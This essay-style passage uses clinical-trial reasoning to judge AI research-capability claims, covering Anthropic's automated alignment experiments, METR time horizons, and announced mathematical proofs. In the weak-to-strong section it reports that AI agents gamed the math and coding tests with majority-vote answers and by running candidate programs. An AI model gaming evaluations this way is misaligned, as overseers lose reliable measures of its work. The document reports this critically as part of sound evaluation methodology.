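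A negative result is more convincing when the trial selected patients in a way that favored the drug. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested drugs that suppress extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and it randomized only patients whose extra beats had fallen by at least 70% during the run-in. The drugs more than doubled mortality. Failure to suppress the extra beats could not explain this result, and because cardiologists were already selecting patients in much the same way, the finding applied directly to their practice. Similarly, if a laboratory picks tasks that suit its model and the model still fails, readers can accept the failure with little discount.

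### Taking a drug away from people it seems to help

In a randomized withdrawal trial, everyone first takes the drug and knows they are taking it. Investigators then randomly assign the people who seem to benefit either to continue or to switch to a placebo. The FDA mentions pain treatments as a natural use of this design, because it would be hard to leave people in pain on a placebo for months.

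Suppose 1,000 people with chronic pain start a new drug, and 400 of them get relief without serious side effects (the numbers are invented). The researchers keep 200 of the 400 on the drug and switch the other 200 to placebo. Twelve weeks later, 70% of the first group and 40% of the second still have relief, a difference of 30 percentage points. If the drug does nothing lasting for the other 600, the average gain across all 1,000 is 0.4 × 30 = 12 points. The trial's headline result would be the 30-point difference, but a doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug to a new patient needs the 12-point average.

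Small trials of this kind can still prove that a drug works. In one trial of 28 patients already taking nifedipine for a type of angina, 5 of the 15 who switched to placebo had to leave early, compared with none of the 13 who stayed on the drug. FDA approved nifedipine for that condition. The trial showed that the drug works for some patients, but it didn't measure how many new patients would respond.

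Stopping a drug can also do more than undo its benefit. Pablos-Méndez and colleagues point out that heart failure patients who came off digoxin had 5.9 times the risk of getting worse as those who stayed on it, whereas starting digoxin only cut hospitalizations for heart failure to 0.72 times the placebo rate. The outcomes differ, so the comparison is loose, but the gap is very wide. In a trial of tacrine for Alzheimer's disease, patients who switched from the drug to placebo fell below their starting level. Part of the drug's apparent benefit may therefore have been harm from withdrawal. A company that measured the value of an AI assistant by taking it away from engineers who rely on it would face the same problem.

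### Patients who had already failed on the rival drug

The closest medical parallel to Anthropic's 129 moments is a trial that enrolls only patients whom the comparison drug has failed to help. Such a trial can be much smaller. In FDA's example, an existing drug works for 80% of patients and a new one works for 90%. A trial in ordinary patients would need about 600 people to show the difference. Fewer than 40 are enough if the sponsor enrolls only the 20% who don't respond to the existing drug and half of them respond to the new one. FDA warns that beating the existing drug in such a trial does not show that the new drug is better for patients in general.

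With the same numbers, the new drug could win the trial and still be worse across all patients. Helping half of the 20% adds 10 points to its overall response rate. To match the existing drug's 80%, it must also work for 87.5% of the patients who were already doing well. If it works for only 60% of them, its overall rate is 0.8 × 60% + 10% = 58%, which is 22 points below the existing drug's, despite a lead of about 50 points in the trial.

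A well-designed trial of patients whose treatment has failed gives some of them that treatment again. One such trial enrolled patients whose severe hypertension had persisted on a combination of three drugs, and randomized them to captopril, another blood pressure drug, or to the same combination. After eight weeks, 36 of the 66 patients on captopril had responded (55%), as had 7 of the 30 given the combination again (23%). Captopril's advantage was therefore about 31 percentage points. If the investigators had compared it only with the patients' earlier failure, they would have attributed all 55 points to the drug.

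Investigators took patients who had not responded to celecoxib and randomized them to either rofecoxib, a similar painkiller for arthritis, or more celecoxib. Both groups improved considerably, with no difference between them. The FDA notes that switching everyone to rofecoxib would have led to the false conclusion that it works where celecoxib fails.

Anthropic's test has no such second attempt. It compares the model's suggestion with the step that had already gone wrong, as if the captopril trial had compared its patients with their own earlier failure. Anthropic could fix this by showing the same 129 moments to other researchers of similar skill, with the same information, and having the same judge compare their suggestions with the original step. The model's 64% would be worse than a colleague's performance if the researchers beat the original step 80% of the time, and better if they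 beat it 50% of the time. This measurement would replace the earlier calculations about equally good models.

Clozapine is an example of how to match a claim to this kind of evidence. The drug treats schizophrenia but causes a potentially fatal blood disorder in more than 1% of patients, so its sponsor had to show a clear advantage over safer drugs. The sponsor enrolled patients who had responded poorly to other antipsychotics in the past and did so again during six weeks on one of them. On a rating of overall condition, 71% improved on clozapine and 37% on an older drug. FDA approved clozapine for the group the sponsor had tested it in, patients who don't respond to other antipsychotics.

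### When the sponsor's drug usually wins

The clozapine trial's report stated whom it enrolled, but readers often can't tell whom a trial enrolled. In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) collected trials that compared newer antipsychotics with one another. Two physicians read 30 abstracts of company-funded trials, with the drug names and doses masked, and rated which drug did better. Their ratings favored the sponsor's drug in 27 of them. When rival companies had each tested the same pair of drugs, their conclusions tended to contradict each other.

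Heres and colleagues looked for features of the trials that could have produced this pattern. Some trials sponsored by risperidone's competitors allowed risperidone doses of up to 12 mg a day, although studies had found that 4 to 8 mg was the best range and that side effects increased above it. Enrollment may also have contributed. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when several newer drugs were tested against it, so some patients may have already tried it without success. The investigators seldom reported whether they had excluded such patients. If they hadn't, these were partly comparator-failure trials, though not labeled as such.

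Heres and colleagues call this speculative. They found most of the possible biases subtle and thought that company trials often had better methods than independent ones. Oostrom later confirmed the main pattern in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024) by comparing psychiatric trials of the same drugs under different sponsors. For example, ScienceBlog reports that the antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of 14 trials funded solely by Effexor's maker and in one of three others. Differences in dose, trial length and patients' initial severity explained little of the effect, while unpublished trials explained more. Those factors don't appear to include earlier failure on the rival drug, so that explanation remains open.

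Readers can make a similar check in AI when two laboratories each publish results for the same pair of rival models. If each model does better in its own maker's report than in the other, readers have grounds to discount the results, even without knowing which choice caused the gap.

### Carrying a result over to other patients

Statisticians call it generalizability when they extend a trial's result to a wider population that includes its participants, and transportability when they extend it to a different population. Both require a sound trial and three further conditions. Investigators must have measured the effect modifiers, which are characteristics that change how well the treatment works and are more common in one population than the other. Every kind of person in the target population must also appear in the trial, a condition called overlap. Finally, investigators must know how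 common each kind of person is in the target population.

Desai and colleagues had all three to a reasonable degree. They knew the blood pressure, kidney function and other characteristics of everyone who entered the run-in, so they could estimate each patient's chance of completing it. They weighted each randomized patient by the inverse of that chance. A patient with a 50% chance of completing the run-in counts as two people, and one with an 80% chance as 1.25, so the weighted group resembles everyone who started. The estimate stayed at 0.80. This weighting can't correct for characteristics that nobody measured, and intolerance is hard to predict, since many patients with the warning signs completed the run-in, according to ReachMD. The 0.84 is therefore useful as a more pessimistic figure.

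Weighting cannot correct for a group of patients that a trial left out entirely. If a trastuzumab trial enrolls no patients with HER2-negative tumors, no weighting of the other patients can show how the drug affects that group. The FDA will sometimes accept a biological argument instead, such as that the patients lack the drug's target. Arguments that strong are rarely available for AI models, because nobody has a comparably reliable theory of which tasks they will fail.

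AI reports can meet all three conditions when the target is a fixed list of questions. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* could reweight by difficulty because the whole original benchmark was available. Anthropic's next-step test meets the conditions only in part. It separates the moments by one obvious effect modifier, whether the researcher was about to go wrong, but there may well be others, such as how quickly a researcher can check whether a step worked. It also doesn't fully meet the overlap condition, because it leaves out middling decisions, or the condition that frequencies be known.

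Clinical trials randomize patients because doctors can't give one patient both treatments from the same starting point. AI developers can make a better comparison by giving the same task to a model and a person, but they lose much of that advantage if they pick the tasks by looking at how the person did. In everyday use, engineers decide which jobs to hand to a model, and presumably hand over the ones they expect it to manage, just as doctors prescribe a drug to patients they expect to respond. Readers can't infer from the success rate on those jobs how the model would do on the jobs the engineers kept.

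The target population is also much less stable in research than in a drug trial. Next year's heart failure patients will mostly resemble this year's, and the drug will be the same molecule. Research work changes as models take over parts of it, increasingly leaving people the tasks that models do badly. If a laboratory measured how often its researchers go wrong this quarter, the figure could be out of date by next quarter, when the laboratory may also be using a new model. Research decisions are also harder to count than patients. An afternoon of debugging might contain three decisions or thirty, depending on who divides it up, and the share of bad ones depends on that choice.

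## Research problems chosen because they can be scored

Some of the best-known demonstrations of AI doing research use problems that a computer can score. An agent, meaning a model that works on its own with tools, proposes an idea, tests it, gets a score within hours and tries again. Developers have a good reason to pick such problems, because outsiders can't easily dispute the result. But automatic scoring also makes the tasks easier, because it gives the agent the feedback it needs to improve. Choosing these tasks resembles predictive enrichment in medical trials, where researchers enroll patients who are more likely to respond to the treatment.

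### The weak-to-strong experiment

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which agents studied how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it, an open problem in AI safety. People may face the same problem if they have to supervise models smarter than themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe the task as "outcome-gradable", unlike most current research on making models behave as intended.

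They scored each method by the share of a performance gap that it recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The teacher is the weak model, and the student is the strong model after learning from it. The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers instead. If the teacher gets 60% of test questions right and the ceiling is 80%, a student that gets 70% has recovered half the gap between them.

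Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a test of predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% within five days, using a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 in computing and model fees.

Wen and colleagues chose the setup partly for speed, using small models so that each training run took less than two hours. They also built tests in mathematics and coding, but the agents found ways to do well on those without solving the problem, so the researchers let them optimize only on the chat test. In mathematics, for example, the agents noticed that the most common answer to a question was often correct. In coding, they ran the candidate programs to see which ones worked.

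The 97% is also a best result, selected using the same questions used to measure it. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some tried many random starting points and kept the luckiest. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made their test set "essentially" a validation set, meaning data for choosing between methods rather than for measuring how well the chosen method performs.

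The results on other data are therefore more informative. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for the best method, which recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The coding figure was still double the human baseline. A second method worked in mathematics but failed in coding. Anthropic also used its production training system to try one method on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4. That method had recovered 78% on the chat test, but the gain on the larger model was half a point, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they didn't draw out the larger model's preferences well enough, but they also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models the agents worked with.

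Anthropic mentions the poor transfer in its June essay and adds that people chose the problem and created the scoring rubric. The experiment is good evidence that agents can make large gains on a well-scored problem, but it doesn't support 97%, or any other single figure, as a rate for research problems in general.

### Ten failures that already had benchmarks

A larger experiment followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents try to correct ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). The researchers chose widely studied failures that a deployed model might plausibly show. They also needed failures with good benchmarks, because the agents worked by raising benchmark scores.

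For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods. Each method got about 30 minutes on one GPU. The agents tried to raise the scores on three to five benchmarks at once. A method scored zero overall unless it improved every benchmark, and the evaluator disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

Chen and colleagues were more careful than Wen and colleagues about fresh tests. They hid one benchmark per failure from the agents, and for all ten failures the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. They then used the hidden benchmarks to choose among the leading methods, so those benchmarks could no longer serve as a clean test of the chosen methods. They tested those with Petri, an automated audit that places a model in adversarial conversations and had played no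 part in the choice. The chosen methods beat the untrained models on almost every failure and conversation length. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times as large. These results deserve a much smaller discount than the 97%, at least for failures of this kind.

One extension of the study has weaker support. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The agent tested more than 50 solutions while optimizing the Petri score, so the 65% is the best of many scores on the measure it was optimizing. A fresh test would probably give a somewhat lower figure.

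To compare the agents with humans, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven.

### Hours, dollars and scored attempts

Neither experiment gave people and agents the same conditions.

| | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| April, time | Two researchers for seven days | Nine agents for five days (800 hours in total) |
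| April, task | Tune four existing methods | Invent any method, with the human baselines to build on |
| August, time | Up to eight hours per idea | Five agents for up to 48 hours per failure |
| August, scored attempts per failure | About four, with no chance to revise | About 150, with a score after each |

If the two researchers in April worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The two sides' costs were closer. At $150 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, 112 hours would cost $16,800, excluding computing. The difference in the task matters more, because the agents had the researchers' code and worked for what Anthropic describes as "five further days" after the researchers had finished. The experiment doesn't show how far two people would have got with 800 hours, a free choice of methods and unlimited scoring.

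In August, the agents had the smaller budget in dollars. Five agents working for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each in model fees cost about $960, while a single human idea could cost $1,200. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because only the agents could learn from each score. They also describe the agents' result as "biased upwards" because it is the best of about 150 noisy scores.

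The size of that bias depends on the noise in the scores. Suppose all 150 methods were equally good and the random error in each score had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The best score would then overstate its method's true performance by about 8 points on average, compared with about 3 points for the best of four. Testing the top-scoring method again would remove this bias. Any remaining advantage would be real, because a laboratory that can make 150 attempts gets to use the best one.

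*How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains that the number of scored attempts also affects results on other tests of automated research. On a set of 75 data science competitions, OpenAI's o1-preview reached a medal-winning score in 16.9% of single attempts, but when it had eight attempts, at least one reached that score in 34.1% of cases. Human results can benefit too. On RE-Bench, a test of research engineering, the human score for 32 hours of work is the best of four separate eight-hour attempts. A comparison is fair only if both sides had the same number of scored attempts, or if the report explicitly compares what each side can do for a given cost.

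### How the starting code sets the multiple

Anthropic's code-speedup test is also scored automatically. The code has to run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The average speedup rose from about 3x to about 52x in under a year. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

Suppose the original code takes 520 seconds to run. A person cuts that to 130 seconds, a speedup of 4 times, and the model cuts it to 10 seconds, a speedup of 52 times. If somebody had already removed the obvious waste, so that the code started at 130 seconds, the model's final version would be identical but its speedup would be only 13 times, and the person's version would count as no improvement. If the code had started at 20 seconds, the model's speedup would be 2 times.

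In this example, the model's version runs 13 times as fast as the person's, whatever the starting point, provided each would still end up with the same final code. This ratio is more useful than the 52-times figure, but it depends on how long the model and the person each worked. With another day, the person might have sped the code up by well over 4 times, and Anthropic's essay gives no time limit for the models.

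METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that measured working time instead. Participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. This figure compares two models, not a model and an unaided person, so it doesn't contradict the 52. It is more relevant to the pace of research because it is a ratio of hours worked, not of program running times.

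### METR's results with and without checkable answers

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization.

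A horizon of 27 hours means that a model can do half of the tasks like METR's that take a researcher 27 hours, not half of everything that takes that long. The choice of tasks affects the result. In January, METR (2026) said of an earlier version that the trend was "somewhat sensitive to task composition". METR had timed people on only 5 of that version's 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated how long the others would take.

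The November update also covered work that is harder to score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, likewise found that none of six models met Epoch AI's employee standard on tasks from the research group's own work. Models are weaker at this kind of work, but Kinniment and colleagues report improvement on the hard-to-score tasks.

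The gap has two likely causes. An automatic score helps agents during the task, as it did in both Anthropic experiments. Without one, an agent can still produce 150 ideas, but it has no reliable way to tell which is best. Automatic scoring also helps before the task, because developers can use it to train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. In mathematics, for example, a program can check a complete formal proof. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that this may not apply where correctness is harder to verify.

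Poor work is also harder to notice without a score. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a bad training method got a low score. But *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes many fuzzy tasks, where the output can look compelling and still contain critical errors that neither people nor agents spot.

It is uncertain how much all this inflates published results. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of time horizons with data from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. I wouldn't use either ratio as a discount, because Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from a general capability index, and the companies' records may include tasks that nobody could have completed. Scorable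 problems can also be harder than ordinary ones if the many researchers competing on them have already found the easy improvements.

### Turning more research into scorable problems

Labs can reply that problems that can't be scored now may be scorable later. Wen and colleagues argue that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimize without overfitting. They also doubt that agents need much research taste, if taste only means choosing directions that turn out well, because trying many different directions might work just as well.

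If they are right, the share of research that agents can score matters more than the speedup on any one task. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Anthropic cites in its essay, shows why:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

How much faster scorable work speeds up research overall depends on the share of research time it takes, assuming everything else takes as long as before. If scorable work takes 50% of the time, making it 4 times as fast makes research 1.6 times as fast overall. Making it 52 times as fast makes research 1.96 times as fast, and no speedup on that half could make research more than twice as fast. If scorable work takes 90% of the time, the same speedup of 52 times makes research 8.5 times as fast. Anthropic discusses a case in which setting directions is a single-digit percentage of the work, but it gives no measurement of that share.

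The two experiments suggest that raising f is possible but takes a lot of work. Chen and colleagues needed several validated benchmarks for each failure, and found that gains from optimizing on a single benchmark didn't generalize. They also note that new or rare failures may have no benchmark, and that some may appear only during days of agent work, which makes feedback slow. Wen and colleagues worked hard to make their tests difficult to cheat on, but none of them predicted the tricks the agents found.

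METR's staff found none of the models' work on designing evaluations useful, so for now people have to do much of the work to make research scorable. A report should include that work in the cost. The $18,000 for the weak-to-strong experiment covers the agents' computing and model fees, but not the time researchers spent building the tests.

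## Announced mathematical results and the attempts behind them

Mathematical research is among the easiest to score, and AI developers have announced some of their most striking results in it. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, discussed the evidence behind such announcements in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. The written version, *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), describes severe reporting bias, in which "successes are announced and failures are not".

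*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) draws four shortcomings from the lecture. Developers often don't disclose how many problems their models attempted, what the attempts cost or how much mathematicians helped, and it is often unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature. The paper adds that nobody systematically compares different models on the same problems. It calls announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator", where the denominator is the number of problems attempted.

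On August 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that its unreleased Astra model had solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science for less than $2,000 each. The programmer Willison (2026) remarked that there was no news on how many other problems OpenAI had spent $2,000 on without success. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes a post in which Noam Brown of OpenAI wrote that the company had tried other major problems and failed, but Brown did not say how many.

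Suppose OpenAI tried 25 problems at $2,000 each to get its ten proofs (the 25 is invented). The success rate would be 40%, and each proof would have cost $5,000. If it tried 1,000 problems to get the same ten proofs, the rate would be 1% and the cost per proof $200,000.

### What a computer-checked proof settles

Many of these results come with proofs in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that a small program, the kernel, can check every step. Epoch AI, which runs the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark, adds a stricter checker called Comparator, which confirms that a submission proves exactly the given statement and uses only the standard axioms, then runs the whole proof through the kernel again.

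Checking proofs in Lean makes hidden attempts less of a problem than relying on a fallible judge. If a human referee wrongly accepts 1% of bad proofs, a laboratory that submits 1,000 bad proofs will have about ten to announce. With Lean it will have practically none. A reader can therefore trust each announced proof without knowing how many attempts failed. To know the success rate, however, the reader needs the number of failures, which Lean can't verify because a failed attempt leaves nothing to check.

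The check also doesn't establish that the formal statement matches the problem people care about, or that the result is new, as *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains. In September, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, with a Lean certificate of about 230,000 lines. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that critics still disputed whether the formal statement captured the informal one. A mismatch is less of a worry when the statement is a few lines long and uses standard definitions, because experts can review it quickly.

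### From 700 open problems to five new solutions

The 20th-century mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogs on a website that marks each one as open or solved. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind ran Gemini on 700 conjectures the site listed as open. Gemini first checked its own solutions, and human experts then judged those that passed.

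| Stage | Problems | Share of 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 700 | 100% |
| Candidate solutions after the model's own checks | 212 | 30% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 9% |
| Addressed the intended question | 13 | 1.9% |
| Seemingly new solutions by the model alone | 5 | 0.7% |

A company could have announced 63 correct solutions to listed Erdős problems without saying anything false. But 50 of them were valid only for the literal wording of the problem and missed what Erdős meant. For another eight problems, the answer was already in the literature.

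The number of new solutions has fallen since the study came out. In the latest version, dated February 5, Feng and colleagues reclassified Gemini's solution to problem 935 as an "independent rediscovery", leaving five. Liu, writing in November, credits the system with four. Counts of new results usually fall, because results are removed when someone finds an older proof, so readers should treat the first published count as an upper limit.

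Older proofs turn up so often because "open" on the website can mean just that nobody has looked hard enough. In October 2025, OpenAI faced a backlash after some of its researchers promoted breakthroughs by GPT-5 on ten Erdős problems (eWeek, *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*). The solutions were already in the literature. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Sawhney and Sellke, 2025) describes GPT-5's contribution more modestly, as locating published solutions to ten problems that the site hadn't marked as known. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro proved problem 397, which turned out to be a question from the 2012 test for choosing China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

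Searching the literature doesn't fully solve this. Feng and colleagues warn of "subconscious plagiarism", where a model reproduces an argument from its training data without anyone noticing. They also conclude that the 13 problems had stayed open because they were obscure, not because they were difficult. The 1.9% rate therefore comes from a list that mixes neglected and famous problems, and the rate on the famous ones could have been close to zero.

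AlphaProof Nexus, an agent that searches for formal proofs, attempted all 353 Erdős statements that volunteers and researchers had then written in Lean for a public library. It resolved nine, or 2.5%. Lean guarantees that the nine proofs are correct, but some statements in the library are only parts or variants of problems. Adamczewski and Bloom traced the nine statements to seven problems and found that the agent had unambiguously resolved four. Bloom's site lists a fifth as solved, although the original wording was vague about what "density" meant and one reading remains open. The other two problems are still open; the agent settled two of the three parts of one and only a variant of the other. To calculate the agent's success rate on problems, a reader would also need to know how many problems the 353 statements cover.

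### Choosing the problems before the run

FrontierMath Erdős avoids many of these difficulties by fixing its problems in advance. In August 2026, Bloom picked the open problems he considered the most difficult and interesting of the 652 on his site. Each had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved it. The resulting 68 conjectures cover 65 problems, and a model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with a $300 budget, 72 hours of working time, and no internet access or human help.

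A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, or 3%. The other four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, resolved none.

Astra also disproved a conjecture from 1931 that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem", but Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count this third success because it cost more than the rules allowed. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI had tracked its spending using another model's lower prices. The solution turned out to have cost $405. A company that was free to choose its results would probably have featured this one most prominently.

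Epoch AI also made extra attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different setups, and reported them separately. Astra resolved five of the 68 conjectures at least once. The cheapest successful attempts on those five cost $1,586 in total, so someone could truthfully have announced that Astra had solved five important problems for an average of $317 each. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 per problem solved. They included 172 completed attempts on 56 conjectures that Astra never resolved.

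The 3% rests on only two successes, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.4% to 10%. A model with a true rate of 3% would score zero on 68 problems about one time in eight, so a zero is weak evidence that any one of the four other models is worse than Astra. Astra's two successes don't look like luck, though, because it resolved one conjecture in all six attempts and the other in all four.

The 3% almost certainly understates how often Astra would solve an open Erdős problem in general, since Bloom chose roughly the hardest tenth. Using the same weighted average as in the bug example, if Astra solved 20% of the other 587 problems, its overall rate would be about 18%. The 20% is hypothetical, and FrontierMath Erdős doesn't measure Astra's actual rate on those problems. The Gemini study doesn't either, because it used an earlier model on a list that still contained many of the neglected problems.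 Models and people have since removed some of the easiest problems from the list, so a much better new model could still have the same success rate.

Requiring proofs in Lean also lowers the score. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane, the written proof was 18 pages long. A later Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), mainly because it had to derive a deep theorem missing from Lean's standard library. A model could find a correct argument and run out of money before finishing the formal version.

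By October 29, people and models had solved 17 of the 68 problems, or 25%, according to Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). That figure includes solutions from outside Epoch AI, with no limit on budget, attempts or human help, so it isn't comparable to Astra's 3%. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release in October.

By October, 17 of the conjectures had been solved and 51 had not. The solutions will eventually enter training data. Epoch AI's remedy is to drop any conjecture solved before a model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest. This keeps the comparison fair but lowers every score, because the conjectures still unsolved in October are likely to be harder than the solved ones.

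### A denominator from OpenAI

The October release also included a count of the problems attempted, which is rare in company announcements. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups and said it had given an internal model about 4,000 problems. If each group corresponds to one problem, the success rate is about 9%.

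As in the Gemini study, the rate depends on what counts as a success. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%. If only full solutions count, the rate is about 6% of the 4,000. If only results with a complete Lean proof count (42% of the 372), it is about 4%. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

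Leech and colleagues report a 45% success rate for an earlier OpenAI announcement. The fivefold difference probably reflects which problems OpenAI chose and how much computing it used on each, so it doesn't mean that the models got worse. The 9% rate applies only to those 4,000 problems. A reader who wants a rate for open problems in general also needs to know how OpenAI picked the 4,000.

The computing figure needs a similar correction. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. But OpenAI attempted nearly 11 problems for each one it published about, so if the failed attempts used about as much computing each, it used about 32 hours for every result. The average may also understate the computing behind the most important results. One of them was the first proof that the Riemann zeta function,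 which governs how prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros in a whole strip of the region where mathematicians couldn't rule them out. OpenAI says this proof didn't come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues suspect it took far more than three hours.

The release gives more detail about human help. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, which leaves little room for a mathematician to steer the work. However, a prompt can itself contain a useful idea, and OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs.

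### Problems with unpublished solutions

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests models on research problems that its contributors have solved but never posted online, so the solutions can't be in the training data and every problem is known to be solvable. In the second round, the organizers ran four AI systems on ten problems, using models publicly available by May 28, 2026. Thirty expert referees reviewed the 39 submissions without knowing which system had written each one. For seven of the ten problems, at least one submission received a passing grade, meaning it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The computation cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

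The 70% counts only the best submission on each problem, so it doesn't measure any single system's success rate. If only one system passed on each of the seven solved problems, 7 of the 39 submissions passed, or 18%. If all four systems passed on each, 28 passed, or 72%. A user with access to one system should expect a success rate within that range. Because there were only ten problems, the 95% interval around the 70% is also wide, from about 35% to 93%.

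FrontierMath Erdős included newer models and still produced scores of 3% or lower. The contrast with First Proof is largely because First Proof's problems have short proofs that a mathematician has already found, while nobody who tried Bloom's problems had solved them. First Proof also accepts proofs in ordinary mathematical English, so the systems didn't have to write them in Lean. Neither result is a general success rate for AI in mathematics, but a reader interested in a particular kind of problem can use the result from the more similar set.

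### When a famous problem falls

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes can differ from its predicted value. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved it by working with Claude. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that a group of independent mathematicians then checked every step with several proof checkers.

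If a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, readers should apply almost no discount to the claim that such a collaboration could do it. Nobody could prove it by luck, so even 10,000 private failures on other problems wouldn't weaken the claim.

The problem's fame strengthens the evidence. Generations of mathematicians had searched for a proof and failed, so readers can judge how hard the problem was without trusting the developer's description. With an obscure Erdős problem, the answer might already be in an old journal, or nobody may have seriously tried to find it.

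A problem's fame also limits a laboratory's freedom to choose its target afterward. A laboratory that tries thousands of problems can see which ones its model solves and then present those as the important ones. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that it was reasonable to suspect this of earlier results but not of this one, because people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance more often than any other challenge. Some choice remains, since a proof of another very famous problem would also have made headlines, but the Clay Mathematics Institute's list of million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems has only seven entries.

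This argument applies only if the result settles the famous version of the problem. In July, Alpöge and Claude Fable 5 disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known claim about polynomial maps, in three or more dimensions. Liu notes that experts care mostly about the two-dimensional case, which remains open. Likewise, OpenAI's September proof was about fluids under an external force, which isn't the Millennium Prize version of the Navier-Stokes problem.

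The Riemann proof tells us hardly anything about how often Claude succeeds on problems of this difficulty, because a reader can't work out a rate from one success and an unknown number of failures. In at least one earlier attempt, which Howlett reported in August in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but made significant progress on a related problem. Alpöge also hasn't disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing power he used, as the blog post *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out.

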